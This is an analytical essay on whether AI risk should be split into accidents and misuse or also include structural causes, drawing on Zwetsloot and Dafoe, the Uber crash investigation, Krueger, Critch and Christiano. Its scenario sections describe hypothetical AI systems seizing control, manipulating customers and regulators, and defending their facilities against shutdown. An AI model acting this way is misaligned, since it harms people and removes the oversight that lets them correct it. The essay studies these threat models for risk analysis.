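# The structural-risk critique of dividing AI danger into accidents and misuse

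## The 2019 essay on accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers have often divided the dangers of artificial intelligence into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse risk is harm from people deliberately using AI for bad ends, as when a fraudster fakes a relative's voice. The structural-risk critique holds that this division leaves out how rivalry between companies or states, bad incentives and weak institutions can push even competent and well-meaning people towards harmful choices. Someone who looks only for accidents and misuse will tend to notice those choices but overlook the pressures behind them.

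The critique matters most for the largest harms. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Much of the writing on how AI might cause one concerns misaligned takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend gain control over humanity. If AI dangers are divided into accidents and misuse, this counts as an accident because nobody intended the behaviour, although the word understates the scale. Some researchers also estimate the probability of these dangers. To take invented figures, a researcher might think that AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and attribute 15 of those percentage points to misaligned takeover, 3 to misuse and 2 to everything else. Such a division of the total among kinds of cause or scenario is a risk allocation.

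In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay for the law and national security website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued against dividing AI danger into accidents and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They wrote that this division had become the prevailing approach in the field and had been useful. They credited worry about misuse with starting conversations about reviewing AI research before publication, and worry about accidents with directing effort towards systems whose workings people can inspect and which do not fail badly in new circumstances.

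They object that the two headings direct attention to the last link in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then focus their remedies there too, by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culpable individuals. The misuse heading implies that the harm would have been prevented if a malicious person had had different motives or less access, and the accident heading implies that it would have been prevented if an engineer had had more patience, skill or caution. Both imply that changing one agent would substantially reduce the risk.

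Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing one actor's behavior would not prevent the harm. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. If one skier doesn't set it off, another can. An exception is a single poisoner with both a rare skill and a rare motive, since stopping that person does remove most of the danger. But if several companies face the same pressure to release a product early, persuading one of them to wait may only change which company has the accident.

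An incentive, rivalry or institutional condition that has this effect is a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the term "structural perspective" for looking for such causes behind any risk, and also at how AI changes the conditions in which people compete. They gave examples of influence in both directions.

### AI's effect on structure

AI might change political, social and economic conditions in ways that put pressure on decision-makers to make harmful or risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested asking whether a technology makes defensive preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, lets some people gain while harming the public, or makes a contest look winner-take-all.

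Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Submarines and mobile missiles serve this purpose because they are hard to find. If AI improved data collection and processing enough for a rival to track them, a state that feared losing its weapons in a crisis would have a reason to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have raised the risk of war, even if no AI system malfunctioned or was used in the war itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this scenario was, but offered it as an illustration that deserved attention.

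Similar reasoning applies to cyber operations. Many analysts in 2019 worried that AI would strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into one another's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once one began. Monopoly is an economic example. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, large companies gain an advantage from their size, and markets concentrate without anyone breaking a rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mentioned the replacement of workers and the erosion of privacy. Later writers took this reasoning much further, to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

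The essay uses 1914 as a precedent. The European powers planned to send their armies to the front by rail, on schedules so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Ham's *War by train timetable* describes the result as a logistical race in which one country's departing trains would provoke the enemy to send its own down the opposing lines. On this reading, governments acting largely from fear and uncertainty ended up in a general war, although the railways worked as designed.

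Historians dispute whether railways helped cause the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor made the strong claim that timetables "imposed" war on the statesmen of Europe, but Ham notes that stopping the trains was difficult but technically possible. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* includes a rival view, that conflicting alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. Contributors to a historians' forum, H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), still treated "war by timetable" as a "vexed question". Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged the debate and used the railways only to show what kind of effect a technology can have.

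How much the dispute weakens the example depends on which rival account is right. If alliances, rather than railways, were the main cause of the war, the general point survives because alliances are also a structural cause. The historian Fritz Fischer and his followers pose a bigger problem because they hold that Germany deliberately sought war. If they are right, one government with different aims might have kept the peace, and 1914 is a poor illustration of a risk that remains when a single agent changes.

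### Structure's effect on AI: the Uber crash

Existing markets, rivalries and institutions also affect how people build and use AI, so they may help cause an event that looks like a plain accident. The essay gives the example of an Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself with a human operator in the driver's seat.

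According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators first blamed "incredibly brittle" vision software, but investigations then showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that system off. They feared that over-sensitive brakes would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. In this account, more and better engineers might have helped, but reducing the risk also meant changing the career and market pressures on them.

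The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final findings nine months after the essay, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They confirm that Uber had deliberately limited the car's braking in two ways. Its driving software suppressed hard braking for one second after registering an emergency, and then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would merely reduce the impact. Uber also set Volvo's factory-fitted automatic brake to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own brake active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

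The early commentators were more right about the vision software than the essay allowed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her previous positions with each switch, so it could not predict her path. Its designers also had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It registered a coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for Uber's system to avoid her within its braking limits.

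The motive is the weakest part of the story. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions competitors, the chief executive or pressure on engineers. Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. This explanation was public well before the essay appeared. Fortune (2018) had reported the company's statement that disabling Volvo's brake would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". There were other technical reasons to disable the Volvo brake. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

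The account of ambition and fear matches an investigation that Business Insider published in late 2018, based on internal documents and seven current and former employees of the unit. According to the investigation, the unit's leaders worried that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and they wanted to give him a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. The email gave safety as the reason, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers who were not paying attention, but the timing suggests that the demonstration may also have played a part. An employee pointed out to the reporters that gentler responses might also make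 for a smoother ride.

So the essay stated as fact a motive that rests on unnamed insiders and a coincidence of dates. The NTSB did not mention competitive pressure. That does not refute the claim, since the agency looks for probable cause and does not assign blame, but its investigators examined the unit's safety culture at length and could have mentioned such pressure if they thought it mattered. The obstacle to keeping the Volvo brake on was real, but Uber removed it within nine months, which fits the insiders' version. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, Uber's engineers had changed their radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority.

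The same findings contain better evidence for more ordinary structural causes. The NTSB named Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing as a contributing factor. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and federal regulators only invited them to submit a safety self-assessment, which nobody evaluated. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. According to Business Insider, Uber conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Counting miles driven without human help gives operators a reason not to take the wheel.

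The crash also tests the avalanche comparison well, because the causal chain had an obvious last link. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Rafaela Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. Changing one agent's behaviour would therefore probably have prevented this death, but it might not have changed the risk of such a death. Another operator, alone and mostly unsupervised, might well have looked down too. People are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and in the eleven months to February 2018 Uber caught 18 of its operators breaking the phone rule, even though supervisors seldom checked the videos.

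Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, who was the last link in the causal chain. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, and that prosecutors had earlier declined to bring criminal charges against Uber.

### A complement, with no numbers

Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change everyone's incentives at once. No authority can do this between countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the international problem was harder. They cited Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents and expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Better engineering alone would not settle that decision. Zwetsloot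 and Dafoe recommended bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy and starting early on shared norms and institutions. They cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as one sign that rival states can sometimes create these.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented the structural perspective as a complement to the accident and misuse perspectives. They did not mention misaligned takeover or human extinction, give probabilities, or rank structural causes against the others. People later disagreed about whether "structural risk" names a separate kind of risk or a way of looking at every kind.

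A researcher who estimates AI risks in terms of rogue systems and bad actors has no obvious place for a structural pathway, a route to catastrophe that has mainly structural causes and needs neither. A nuclear war that begins because both sides fear for their submarines, for example, might get a token probability or none. The estimate for takeover can also hide the role of competition, if a company releases a misaligned system because it fears coming second. But a researcher may have thought hard about rivalry and institutions and still consider takeover the most likely catastrophe. When risk allocations give most of their weight to misaligned takeover, it is therefore unclear how much of that weight comes from the evidence and how much from having started with only accidents and misuse.

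## Whether structural risk can be given a share of the total

Sam Clarke, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone, who also works on AI policy, think nobody can say what share of AI risk to attribute to structural causes until somebody defines "structural risk" more tightly. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), they accepted the main claims of the 2019 essay. But they had seen people use the term for different things, and had themselves become confused about where structural risk stopped and accident or misuse risk began.

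Clarke and Whittlestone concluded that structure is primarily a perspective, which a researcher can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Asking what proportion of AI risk is structural is therefore like asking what proportion of diseases are epidemiological, when epidemiology is a way of studying any disease. They suggested asking instead how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They also accepted that an author could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as the author says so and accepts a vague boundary.

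### Two narrower groups

Clarke and Whittlestone thought the perspective still identified two groups of risks worth naming. These groups correspond to the two directions of influence in the 2019 essay.

They called one group "AI risks with structural causes". It includes the Uber crash, which they also counted partly as an accident. In another case, which is partly misuse, researchers publish powerful language models because their careers reward publication, and other people use the models to produce misinformation. Their last example is a slow loss of control, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind.

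The other group is "non-AI" risks that AI makes worse, where the final harm need not involve an AI system. It includes monopoly, the erosion of privacy and the threat to nuclear deterrence. Clarke and Whittlestone added the case of AI speeding up biotechnology research until dangerous techniques reach people who want to do damage.

Neither group could be given a share of the total, because both overlap with accidents and misuse. The slow loss of control shows how hard the overlap is to define. Clarke and Whittlestone first defined accident risk as AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Later they wrote that the slow loss of control is not an accident, because it can happen without anyone being incompetent. By their first definition it may well be one, since the companies in such scenarios usually do not intend their systems to end up in charge. The first test depends on the system's behaviour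 and the second on the developer's competence, so a whole family of takeover scenarios can count as accidents under the first but not the second.

In a later comment under the post, Clarke went further and doubted that the division was worth having. Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. A researcher could call a risk misuse if it is mostly malice, an accident if it is mostly incompetence and structural if it is mostly incentives, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean. Clarke's own *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) has no structural class. It sorts dangers largely by what happens, with one branch for AI systems that seek power and others for dangers such as nuclear war, lasting totalitarianism and a future in which competition has left humanity powerless. The scheme includes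 several structural pathways without requiring anyone to decide whether they are "structural".

### Krueger's case against "accident"

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Krueger expected companies to release dangerous systems recklessly, as they tend to do with any technology that harms outsiders when no regulation stops them. In Krueger's view, calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Krueger also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

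The usage Krueger criticized comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. This definition includes harms that people foresaw as well as harms they didn't. Krueger agreed that the word had probably been useful there for showing that AI could do harm without a malicious user, but thought that people go from thinking of a harm as "unintended" to thinking of it as "unforeseeable". Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and less to either word.

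Some commenters on Krueger's post disputed what the word "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural", rather than "accident", sounded as if nobody in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, gave the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. President Carter's commission on the "accident" there assigned plenty of blame.

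Usage in other fields supports both sides. Aviation still uses "accident" for crashes that investigators take very seriously, while many people in road safety now avoid the word. *Injuries are not accidents*, a public health article, makes Krueger's complaint about injuries in general, that the word suggests random events when many injuries are preventable. Among people worried about AI, a post titled *Proposal* (2023) recommended the opposite of what Krueger wanted. It suggested describing unaligned AI as an accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident, so that newcomers would not mistake it for misuse.

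Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point about blame, but worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. This is a better argument than the one about blame because it does not depend on a word's connotations. It also resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earlier point about remedies that address only the last step in a causal chain.

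Other replies defended the underlying distinction, whatever its name. Byrnes wanted to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Byrnes wrote that newcomers often assume warnings about AI are about the deliberate case, even after many corrections. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the distinction natural and thought it should depend on results. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but cannot control the system, Bensinger would call the disaster an accident, because the motive made no difference to the outcome.

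Bensinger also worried that if "recklessness" replaced "accident", as another commenter had suggested, engineers who do not feel reckless would think the warning was about somebody else, and discussion would shift from the properties of AI systems to the psychology of their makers. Bensinger's own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Byrnes conceded that accident and misuse don't cover everything. In a war with advanced AI on both sides, each side's system might do what its generals asked, and humanity might die in the crossfire. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger replied that the generals had not intended extinction either, so even "intended" is less clear than it seems. Byrnes considered such cases peripheral. The central case, in Byrnes's view, was a power-seeking system that kills everyone, which is plainly unintended.

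So the two disagreed partly about which catastrophes are typical. Distinguishing intended from unintended harm works well for someone who mainly expects takeover but badly for someone who mainly expects wars like this one. This complicates the suspicion that a narrow division inflates estimates of takeover, since researchers may prefer the division because they already think takeover is likely.

### From intent to accident

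In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, Krueger offered a finer scale, borrowed from law. Intent is at the top and corresponds roughly to misuse. Oblique intent comes next, and means knowing that the harm will follow as a side effect without aiming at it. Recklessness means knowing there is a chance of the harm, and negligence means not knowing of a chance one should have known about. "Accident" covers only harm that the person could not have been expected to foresee.

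The scale fills the gap between accident and misuse, where Krueger thinks most of the danger lies. Using it requires evidence of what people knew, which can be hard to get. Krueger objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised that switching off a brake would probably make the car less safe. But there is little evidence of what they thought, and their conduct might count as reckless or negligent, depending on what they believed about the chance of a crash.

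The scale also does not measure structure, because it grades what one person or company knew. Two companies can be equally reckless even if one is under pressure from a close rival and the other is merely greedy. A regulator who wanted to prevent the next case would need to know whether the company was responding to competition or to greed.

### Kilian's three classes

Kyle Kilian, of the Transformative Futures Institute, tried to turn the perspective into a classification. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts structural risks mainly by what comes first. In "antecedent structural causes", a social condition precedes the dangerous AI, as when a race leads a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society, as when recommendation algorithms push people towards more extreme views. These classes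 resemble Clarke and Whittlestone's groups but are wider. Kilian's examples of an AI system cause include someone using AI to design a biological weapon, which most people would call misuse.

The new class is "deleterious feedback loops", in which each effect strengthens its own cause. Kilian's example is the rivalry between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, which encouraged a black market and a faster build-up of China's own chip industry. Each government could describe its step as a response to the other's. A list of separate causes would not capture this feedback, and neither would a one-off estimate of the pressure on a company or state, because the pressure grows as people respond to it.

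Feedback loops also undermine the classification. Kilian acknowledged "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since it is difficult to sort risks by what came first when causes feed back into each other. Kilian also wrote that all structural risks involve feedback loops. If so, the third class is a feature of the other two. Kilian added that structural risks are hard to disentangle and that it can be clearer to treat structure as a perspective, the view Clarke and Whittlestone had started from.

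Kilian did not estimate a share either. The paper proposes an index of how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armies have adopted it, how well policy is keeping up and how much people depend on it. Kilian says these figures would track the forces behind the risks without quantifying any particular risk. Kilian nevertheless cited both Krueger and Clarke for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural. Krueger holds a similar view, but Clarke and Whittlestone had argued that such statements make no sense without a definition.

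### One takeover under eight labels

Suppose a company plans three months of safety tests for a new AI system. It learns that a rival will launch in two weeks, cuts the tests to ten days and releases its system first. One of the cancelled tests would have revealed that the system was pursuing goals of its own. After the release, the system seizes control, which nobody at the company wanted.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree to assign every large-scale harm from AI to exactly one of six types. The tree sorts harms first by whether one identifiable group created the technology, then by whether that group expected a major impact, whether it expected a substantial risk to society, and whether it intended harm. Intentional harms are then divided between those caused by states and those caused by criminals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and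 colleagues, 2025) counts a harm as structural only if changing one person or one system would not have prevented it.

| Definition | Label for the takeover | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Accident | Someone at the company wanted the takeover |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | AI risk with structural causes, and also an accident | The company had cut the tests with no rival near |
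| Clarke's later comment | A mixture of incentives and incompetence | Nothing, since Clarke sets no threshold |
| Bensinger's reply | Accident | Little: a failed attempt at dictatorship would count too |
| Krueger's legal scale | Recklessness, if the company knew there was a chance of this | Negligence if it should have known, accident if it could not have |
| Kilian | Structural cause that came first | Feedback loop, if the rival cuts its own tests in response |
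| Critch and Russell | "Willful indifference", if the company expected a substantial risk | "Worse than expected", if it did not |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Also structural, if the rival's system would have taken over anyway |

The company skips the same tests in every row, and the same system takes control. The labels differ because the definitions depend on different facts: what the company wanted, what it knew, or what its rival would have done. Some of these facts matter a great deal for preventing a repeat. If the rival was about to release an equally dangerous system, persuading this company to wait would have delayed a takeover by only a few days.

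A set of labels can divide up a total only if each scenario gets exactly one label, and most published lists do not guarantee that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes its categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Critch and Russell's tree meets the condition, so a researcher could divide the total risk among its six types. But none of its questions is about competition. Its type for diffuse responsibility covers only harms for which no single group is mainly accountable, so it would exclude a disaster that resulted from a race between two well-known companies if one of them was mainly accountable.

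The choice of label can greatly change the structural share. Take again the invented 20% estimate, with its 15 points for misaligned takeover, 3 for misuse and 2 for everything else. Suppose that every takeover in it happens like the one above, and that the last 2 points all come from structural pathways. Two people who agree on what might happen and how likely it is can then differ on whether 10% or 85% of the risk is structural, because one classifies the takeovers as accidents and the other classifies them as structural.

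Krueger's claim that most of the risk is structural is therefore compatible with an estimate that gives most of its weight to takeover. Krueger made this point, noting that structural risk is not a synonym for risk "not caused by out-of-control AI". To show that such an estimate is wrong, a critic would have to make the narrower claim that it gives too little weight to catastrophes that require neither an AI takeover nor a bad actor.

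A researcher can estimate a share for that narrower class because it excludes the takeovers in the example, no matter how much competition contributed to them. The class includes Byrnes's war, as long as both systems follow orders. The slow loss of control is harder to classify. If the AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, it is a gradual kind of misaligned takeover. If they do what their owners ask, and people lose influence because nobody can afford to keep employing them, it is a structural pathway. Researchers need to specify which of these they mean before their shares can be compared with anyone else's.

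Even well-defined shares are a poor guide to what to work on, as Clarke argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in reply to a reader who wanted to derive priorities from a survey of researchers. The survey's scenarios overlapped and its respondents were very uncertain, but Clarke also gave a reason that would hold even with better data. Some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely, so neither risk's share reflects their value.

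## Scenarios of catastrophe with no rogue system and no bad actor

A war between obedient AI systems would be sudden. Researchers have also described slower catastrophes, most of them versions of the gradual loss of control. They do not always make clear whether these would still happen if the AI systems did what their owners wanted, and much of the debate about the scenarios is over this question.

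### Pursuing what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early and influential example. Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought the usual picture of a malicious system taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong, and described two other ways things could go badly. Part 1 of the post describes a failure without a rogue system, while Part 2 describes a form of misaligned takeover in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

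It starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase an investor's wealth on paper than the investor's real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between progress on measurable goals and progress on the others, because it can test an enormous number of strategies against whatever people can measure.

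Companies at first earn more by giving customers what they want, but eventually it becomes most profitable to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police forces lower the number of complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. For a while people notice and correct the measures. But the system grows more complicated until human reasoning can't correct it, and people have to leave the corrections to trial and error as well, aimed at another measurable goal.

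No individual or country can easily stop this. A state that holds back falls behind economically and militarily. People may also never all agree that something has gone wrong, since they do get richer for a while, and the appearance of prosperity is one of the measurable goals.

Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the story, the AI advisers that persuade investors their money is changing the world are not really trying to do what those investors want. So part 1 assumes misalignment, although a mild kind that involves no plotting.

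The mild stage may also be short. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers came away thinking that AI never takes control by force in these scenarios, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He said that Part 1 covers the last period in which people could still have changed course, and that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. Shulman doubted that the mild stage was stable at all. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, unless they had lost the power to do so, in which case they would go on to lose nearly everything else. Christiano later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could not undo the manipulation because almost everything in the world would by then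 be done by AI systems that did not want them to.

### A web of companies that needs no people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which contains several versions of one story. Software companies sell AI tools that recommend business decisions, and managers find that the tools can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so the tools spread through nearly every industry. Highly automated firms in construction, utilities and manufacturing make deals faster than anyone else and increasingly trade with one another. They eventually form a "production web" that can operate without outside input, and software and robots replace nearly all of its workers, who leave with generous retirement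 packages.

Few people object, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators no paper trail. The courts can do little, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. Production then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

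All the versions end in extinction. In another, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. A fast version gets out of control in little more than a year.

Critch calls what the versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process keeps going when someone interferes with one participant, and it does not depend on who takes which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and anyone can lead. Critch's story adds pressure to rejoin the process, which is missing from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche, where nothing drags a skier who stays at home back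 onto the slope. A firm that slows down loses business to firms that don't, so it has to speed up again or shrink. This is why Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop.

Critch thought that two kinds of remedy were probably both necessary. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and governments and companies could find more cooperative ways of dealing with one another and reduce the competition to produce.

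One reader who admired the post doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes punish changes they dislike. The reader expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these objections. Still, the control loop is only as strong as the penalty for being slow, which is not estimated in the story.

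### Whether competition harms people whose AI serves them

Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised the more serious objection that the disasters in Critch's story seemed to happen because the AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense, since the management tools do not serve their owners. Christiano agreed, and asked why a firm whose AI did serve its shareholders would ever stop benefiting them. Such a firm would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as the rest. Competition explains why firms invest heavily, but not what they do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, this firm's AI would work hard to secure some for its shareholders.

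Critch replied with a story about a board of directors and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Boards at other companies do the same. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may make harder. Each company drifts away from what people want, although its owners approved every step.

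Christiano still counted this as misalignment. He saw an AI that keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting further from what they really want as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding "almost perfectly aligned" up to "aligned", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The comparison assumes that small errors accumulate, which they would if boards stopped meeting altogether but not if somebody kept correcting the errors.

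This part of the dispute is largely about words, since both thought the systems in the story fail their owners. They also disagreed about how much an owner loses by insisting on AI that doesn't fail them. This loss is called the alignment tax, and it is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of a misaligned one. If the tax is small, owners can build aligned systems and stay competitive, but if it is large, competition favours owners who don't.

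To show how little a modest handicap matters, Christiano imagined an economy where investors save 99% of their income on average, but one saves only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share would have fallen by about half. Even that may be too pessimistic. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the investor's wealth multiplies by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, so the share falls by less than a third. But an investor who could save only half would be left with about a hundredth of the original share. The argument is therefore strong if serving people slows growth by a few per cent, but fails if it halves growth. Christiano thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would be very cheap in such a rich economy, and that the total cost would be small unless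 alignment itself turned out to be hard.

Critch expected failures of coordination to do a lot of additional harm. Two cultures might both want to preserve human values, while one of them contains a group that cares only about efficient production. That group would make its own culture richer, and the rival culture would copy it to keep up. Groups that want only production may also find it easier to cooperate with one another than people with complicated and conflicting values. Christiano asked for a concrete example of this easier cooperation. He argued that American manufacturers who gave their methods away to Chinese ones would do worse than those who sold them, so it was unclear to him why competition would favour giving them away. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and planned to address the confusion in another post. His example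 shows that firms can cooperate, but it doesn't show that they would cooperate better than the people they would outcompete.

Shulman objected that governments could intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion in 2021, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including them. A handful of governments could then agree to slow down, and could accept a large alignment tax while staying ahead of everyone else. Shulman conceded that this might change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

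Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system or group takes over the world. Shulman pointed out that the 10% could include a rebellion by AI systems from several companies. Reasonably good alignment would prevent such a rebellion, so part of the 10% may be the risk of misaligned takeover by several systems instead of one, and takeover is not necessarily the smaller risk in Critch's estimates.

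One scenario in the exchange involves no unintended goals. A commenter imagined governments handing military decisions to AI systems that are honest and loyal but bad at bargaining. Each system recommends making automatic threats, each government accepts the advice, and a crisis triggers the threats faster than anyone can intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much to such incompetent systems, and thought that an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter was less sure that leaders would judge their systems' competence correctly, especially under pressure to deploy them quickly. If plausible, the scenario is a structural pathway, but it requires an AI that seems capable enough for governments to trust it with a war and yet can't foresee how the war will go.

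### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) described how humans could lose influence without any AI seeking power. It first considered why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Voters and consumers deliberately steer these systems to some extent. But the systems have also always needed human labour and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

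Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that lets them influence what companies produce. Firms adopt AI because it is cheaper, works without rest and copies easily, and because employing people involves wages, taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. The change can begin before AI can do the work, because firms and students have little reason to invest in skills that AI will soon have. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from an extreme one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and people can no longer afford necessities.

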